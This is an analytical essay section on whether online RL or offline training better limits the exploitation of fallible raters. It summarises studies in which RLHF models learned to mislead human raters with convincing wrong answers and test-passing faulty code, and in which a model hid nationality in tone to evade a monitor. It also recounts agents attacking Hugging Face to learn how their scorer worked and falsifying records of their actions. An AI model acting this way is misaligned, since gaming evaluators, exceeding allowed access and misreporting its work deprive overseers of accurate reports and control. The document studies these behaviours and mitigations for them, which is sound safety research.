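Steven Byrnes raised this question in 2025 in reply to Dearnaley's case against RL. He argued that if RL is the only way to build AI that matches or exceeds people, a plan to align AI without RL amounts to a plan not to build such AI. For years he had expected a limit to how capable imitation could make language models, and he saw the growth of RL with checkable rewards as a small confirmation.

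Dearnaley replied that a rater good enough for RL could instead label recorded behaviour as acceptable or not, and developers could use those labels for conditional training. He claimed that this would work as well as RL and give more predictable results, because the model would stay within the range of its data. RL would be necessary only if developers had no other way to produce some of the examples.

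Byrnes thought this was the problem. His example was an AI that invents a new kind of business, founds the company and builds it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Nobody can collect examples of an untried plan, and human founders can't write down all the thoughts that led to their decisions. Dearnaley suggested starting with an AI that advises executives and using its records to train one to do the job itself. He accepted that RL makes some things easier, but doubted that it is ever strictly necessary. He also allowed that some raters, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, might have no flaws to exploit, though he didn't see how to build one for alignment.

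Byrnes also posed the challenge of building, without RL, a program that plays a new chess variant far better than any person. Another commenter pointed out that one could edit the rules of an old chess engine, which searches through possible moves and needs no RL. Byrnes conceded that his example was bad. Editing the engine works because people had already written a good search program and a way to evaluate positions.

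Dearnaley's method also depends on earlier work to supply its successful examples. If those examples come from the model's own attempts, and each improved model generates the next set, the method becomes the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, in which repeatedly imitating selected responses approaches the result of RL.

The Rufus-Air results partly support both sides. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. RL on reasoning then lowered this to 88.0% while improving its science score. Imitation was enough to teach a difficult skill, but the examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it with large-scale online RL. Chang and colleagues could skip the online search for good solutions because another team had already done it. Their model could also have copied any bad behavior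 that DeepSeek-R1 had learned by exploiting its evaluators.

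## Which is safer when raters cannot judge the work

Online training's advantage on hard tasks depends on a reliable evaluator, so the trade-off changes when people have only a few minutes to judge a long argument or an unfamiliar program. Their verdict then depends partly on how the work looks. Online training searches for whatever improves that verdict, and making a wrong answer convincing may be easier than correcting it.

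Offline training searches less for answers that exploit evaluators, but it still learns from the raters' errors. If raters preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, that pair teaches the model little about how to be right.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested online training with human raters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for APPS problems, and the researchers used each problem's full set of tests to determine correctness.

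The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

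Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had done the work.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after PPO |
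|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on programs from the PPO model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

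Before PPO, the model that answered questions sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After PPO, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Programs also became harder to read after PPO, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the PPO model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The starting model's program passed 58% of the official tests, yet its error was easy to find.

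### A dispute over missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable, so the model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward models received only the arguments, not the passages, so they couldn't check whether the arguments were true.

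They reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which also gave its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. That definition doesn't cover a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive. Detecting this would require human raters, which the rerun didn't have.

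In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that many developers still cut long inputs. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The first point doesn't make the experiment a good guide to training with full inputs. As for the second, raters do sometimes lack that time, but those in the final study had the passages, so the reward model had less information than they did.

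The dispute makes the size of the effect on questions uncertain. For the programs, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They didn't rerun that experiment. Their successful rerun of the question experiment suggests that the same kind of online training can improve correctness when the evaluator has the evidence, even if its preferences come from ordinary chat users.

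### What offline training does with unreliable verdicts

Neither team trained a model offline, so their results can't show whether DPO would have misled raters less. The lie-detector study compares the two kinds of training, but it uses a formula in place of human raters.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested DPO with evaluators weaker than the model being trained. A small language model wrote example answers for a larger one to imitate, and a classifier built on the same small model then compared the larger model's responses. The tasks were grade-school math, database queries and following instructions safely. The training was semi-online because DPO ran in rounds with new responses. The study didn't include PPO.

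Even with flawed examples, the larger models became more accurate than the small ones that had taught them. But DPO on the small models' comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger models worse. In math, DPO improved the model when the evaluator making the comparisons knew the right answers.

The strength of the KL penalty explains much of this. With perfect comparisons, a weaker penalty gave better results because the model could move further from its flawed starting point. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty led to overoptimization, and only a strong one left any improvement. The strong penalty protected the model from the evaluator's errors, but it also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes it had copied from its examples, which prevented most of the possible gain.

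Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to revise the examples. They trained two models on separate halves of the data, and each wrote new answers for the half it hadn't seen. If the evaluator preferred a new answer, it could replace the old one, with at most 15% of the answers changing per round. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised set. This model moved further from the original fine-tuned model than DPO did, and it was more accurate. The evaluator still mattered, because replacing answers without comparisons made the models worse.

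The team repeated the test with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Repairing the examples again beat DPO. However, the results resembled those with reliable comparisons, so these answers were probably easy to judge even in a hurry, and the human test is weak evidence about work that raters can't judge.

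*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also shows how much DPO can depend on its judge. In one set of runs on grade-school math, DPO raised accuracy by 7.7 points with a strong judge and by 1.5 points when the model judged itself, while random verdicts lowered it by 0.1 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, which was already more accurate, using the strong judge instead of the model itself made almost no difference. Random verdicts are a mild test of bad judging because their errors tend to cancel out, whereas raters who are systematically wrong push every update in the same direction.

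DPO can also make a model harder to supervise even when its preference labels are sound. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised training, RL and DPO. For DPO, the preferred response was always the correct label from the data, and the rejected one was a wrong label or, for some tasks, an empty answer. Supervised training left the model's confidence well matched to its accuracy, while both RL and DPO made the match worse. A reviewer who uses the model's confidence to choose which answers to check would be less reliable at picking out the wrong ones.

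### Comparing models of equal ability

Most comparisons give each method a similar amount of data or training. This is reasonable for choosing an algorithm but can mislead about safety, because the resulting models may differ greatly in ability. An offline model that attempts little may produce few convincing errors just because it is less useful. Developers who need a more capable model will use a larger one, collect more data or copy solutions from a model trained online, and each of these can bring its own risks.

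A fairer comparison matches the models on true quality, measured with answer keys or slow expert review instead of the training evaluator. Developers could save versions of the online model throughout training and pick the one that solves as many tasks as the finished offline model. This version may have searched much less than the final one. Bringing the offline model up to the final online model's quality is harder, because more offline training can make a model worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports this for DPO.

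Neither the lie-detector study nor the study of bold text and lists matched its models on ability, so neither shows which method exploits the evaluator less at equal ability.

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after PPO, at nearly equal ability. On the tasks tested, correctness hardly changed, so the number of failures stayed about the same, but raters accepted 50% to 62% more of the wrong work after PPO.

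### Counting the errors that pass review

When online training does improve ability, the balance is less obvious. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that a model solves and $f$ the share of its failures that pass review. Then

$$\text{undetected errors per task} = (1-a)f, \qquad \text{undetected errors per solved task} = \frac{(1-a)f}{a}$$

Suppose an offline model attempts 1,000 tasks, solves 400 and gets 30% of its failures past the reviewers. An online model gets 50% of its failures past them. These invented rates are close to the ones Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after PPO. The result depends on how many more tasks the online model solves:

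| Model | Solved | Failed | Failures that pass review | Undetected errors per 100 tasks | Undetected errors per 100 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 400 | 600 | 180 | 18 | 45 |
| Online, small gain | 500 | 500 | 250 | 25 | 50 |
| Online, medium gain | 550 | 450 | 225 | 22.5 | 41 |
| Online, large gain | 700 | 300 | 150 | 15 | 21 |

With the small gain, the online model leaves more undetected errors both per task and per solved task. With the large gain, it leaves fewer on both measures because it fails half as often, even though reviewers are more likely to miss each of its failures. With the medium gain, it leaves more per task but fewer per solved task. In this example, the online model has to solve more than 640 tasks to leave fewer undetected errors per task, but only about 527 to leave fewer per solved task.

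Errors per task matter more when the number of tasks is fixed, such as when a hospital has one scan to read for each patient. Errors per solved task matter more when people need a set amount of good work and keep submitting tasks until they have it. Both rates weight all errors equally, so a few disastrous errors could outweigh a difference in either rate.

At equal ability, the model with the lower $f$ leaves fewer undetected errors. If developers stopped the online run at 400 solved tasks and 35% of the model's failures passed review, it would leave 210 undetected errors, compared with 180 for the offline model. If a stronger offline model solved 700 tasks and still only 30% of its failures passed review, it would leave 90, compared with 150 for the online model after its full run. But the stronger offline model's $f$ might rise above 30%, since a more capable model may also write more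 convincing mistakes without any training that rewards them.

Capable agents may also raise $f$ by targeting the review process itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated such a case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that required them to break into software and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were mistakenly impossible. Agents found a way to generate the flags without breaking in, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about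 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

The case shows that agents can focus heavily on how they are scored. It isn't evidence that online training makes this more likely than offline training does, because METR didn't compare training methods and earlier incidents during training were outside its scope.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers who want the abilities that come from online training can try to limit exploitation in other ways, most directly by replacing a fallible judge with an automatic check. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding answers only if they matched the answer key and programs only if they passed every test. Correctness improved, and although raters still accepted more wrong work than before training, the increase was much smaller than with the original rewards. Raters who judged programs also got better at knowing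 when their own verdicts were right.

This approach limits the reward for persuasion, but developers need an answer key or a thorough set of tests, which they often lack for the very tasks that raters can't judge. It also doesn't reward anything the check leaves out. The question-answering model learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well, so raters were often unsure whether to believe it. Automatic checks can also be unreliable, as when training against the two easiest tests per problem produced the misleading programs.

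### Repairing the evaluator

Developers can also let the model find the evaluator's mistakes and then correct them. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining a reward model on the latest model's responses reduced overoptimization but required new labels in every round.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to reduce that cost. They start from a reward function written by a person, such as one that rewards self-driving cars for a high average speed. An agent trained on it might keep traffic fast by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. Each round of their method has three steps:

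1. An agent trains on the current reward function.
2. Raters compare its behaviour with that of a reference agent, which can be mediocre.
3. The program learns a correction $g_t$ from all comparisons so far and adds it to the original reward function:

$$r_{t+1} = r_{\text{original}} + g_t$$

The training loss discourages changes to the original reward function where it already matched the raters' preferences. Where it didn't, the loss encourages lowering the score of the rejected behaviour more than raising the score of the preferred one. The method can therefore correct a few overrated actions instead of learning the whole reward from scratch. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than other methods to perform well.

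These benchmarks involved control problems, not language models, and the program generated the raters' preferences from the true reward. The simulated raters therefore made random mistakes but had none of the consistent bias that retraining can't correct. Repair limits errors that raters can recognize once they see them, and it requires repeated training and labelling.

### Pessimistic scoring

Developers can also apply pessimism when choosing among a model's answers, instead of building it into an offline loss. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares such a method with best-of-n sampling. On grade-school math problems, with an imperfect reward model as the judge, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method, which accepts or rejects samples based on the same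 chi-squared penalty as χPO, didn't lose accuracy as the number of samples grew.

Pessimism can't recover information that the evaluator lacks. The paper proves that for any method of choosing answers, there is a case in which the result falls short of a good model by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the evaluator's average squared error on the reference model's answers, and $C^*$ measures coverage, as in χPO's guarantee. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the evaluator's typical error is 0.1. If the reference model gives the good answer once in 16 samples, $C^*$ is 16 and the unavoidable shortfall is 0.1. If it does so once in 400 samples, the shortfall is 0.5.

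Pessimism therefore limits the damage from rare, overrated answers, but it also makes the model less likely to give a rare answer that is excellent. This is a serious drawback on hard tasks, where good answers are often rare. Like the pessimistic offline losses, this pessimism offers little protection against a consistent error, such as raters overrating confident answers.

### Rewarding each step for how it looks in advance

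Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, focus on exploits that take several steps, where an early action helps a later one earn an undeserved reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, the two methods train an agent to maximize

$$\text{ordinary RL: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^I + r_i^A$$

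In the second expression, $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer thinks are good. It gains nothing from an early step whose hidden purpose is to manipulate a later evaluation.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary RL led the model to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same scores but did not reward the tests for the later program's success. This lowered the measured reward but produced better programs. The team had told the model to act as a bad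 programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary training.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

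MONA can prevent such exploits even if the overseer would never detect them, but the overseer has to judge each step before seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated loan decision, the model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. In a grid game, agents with less accurate approval had to optimize over more steps to perform well, and optimizing over too many steps brought the exploit back.

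It also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that just printed the expected answers. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer, like those that misled raters in the study by Wen and colleagues, also takes a single step. Developers can divide work into steps small enough to judge, but even some short answers are hard to judge.

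The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. In 2025 they thought this drawback was too serious for the systems of the time and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They intend MONA for more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to evaluate and which might learn to evade a monitor if developers trained against it.
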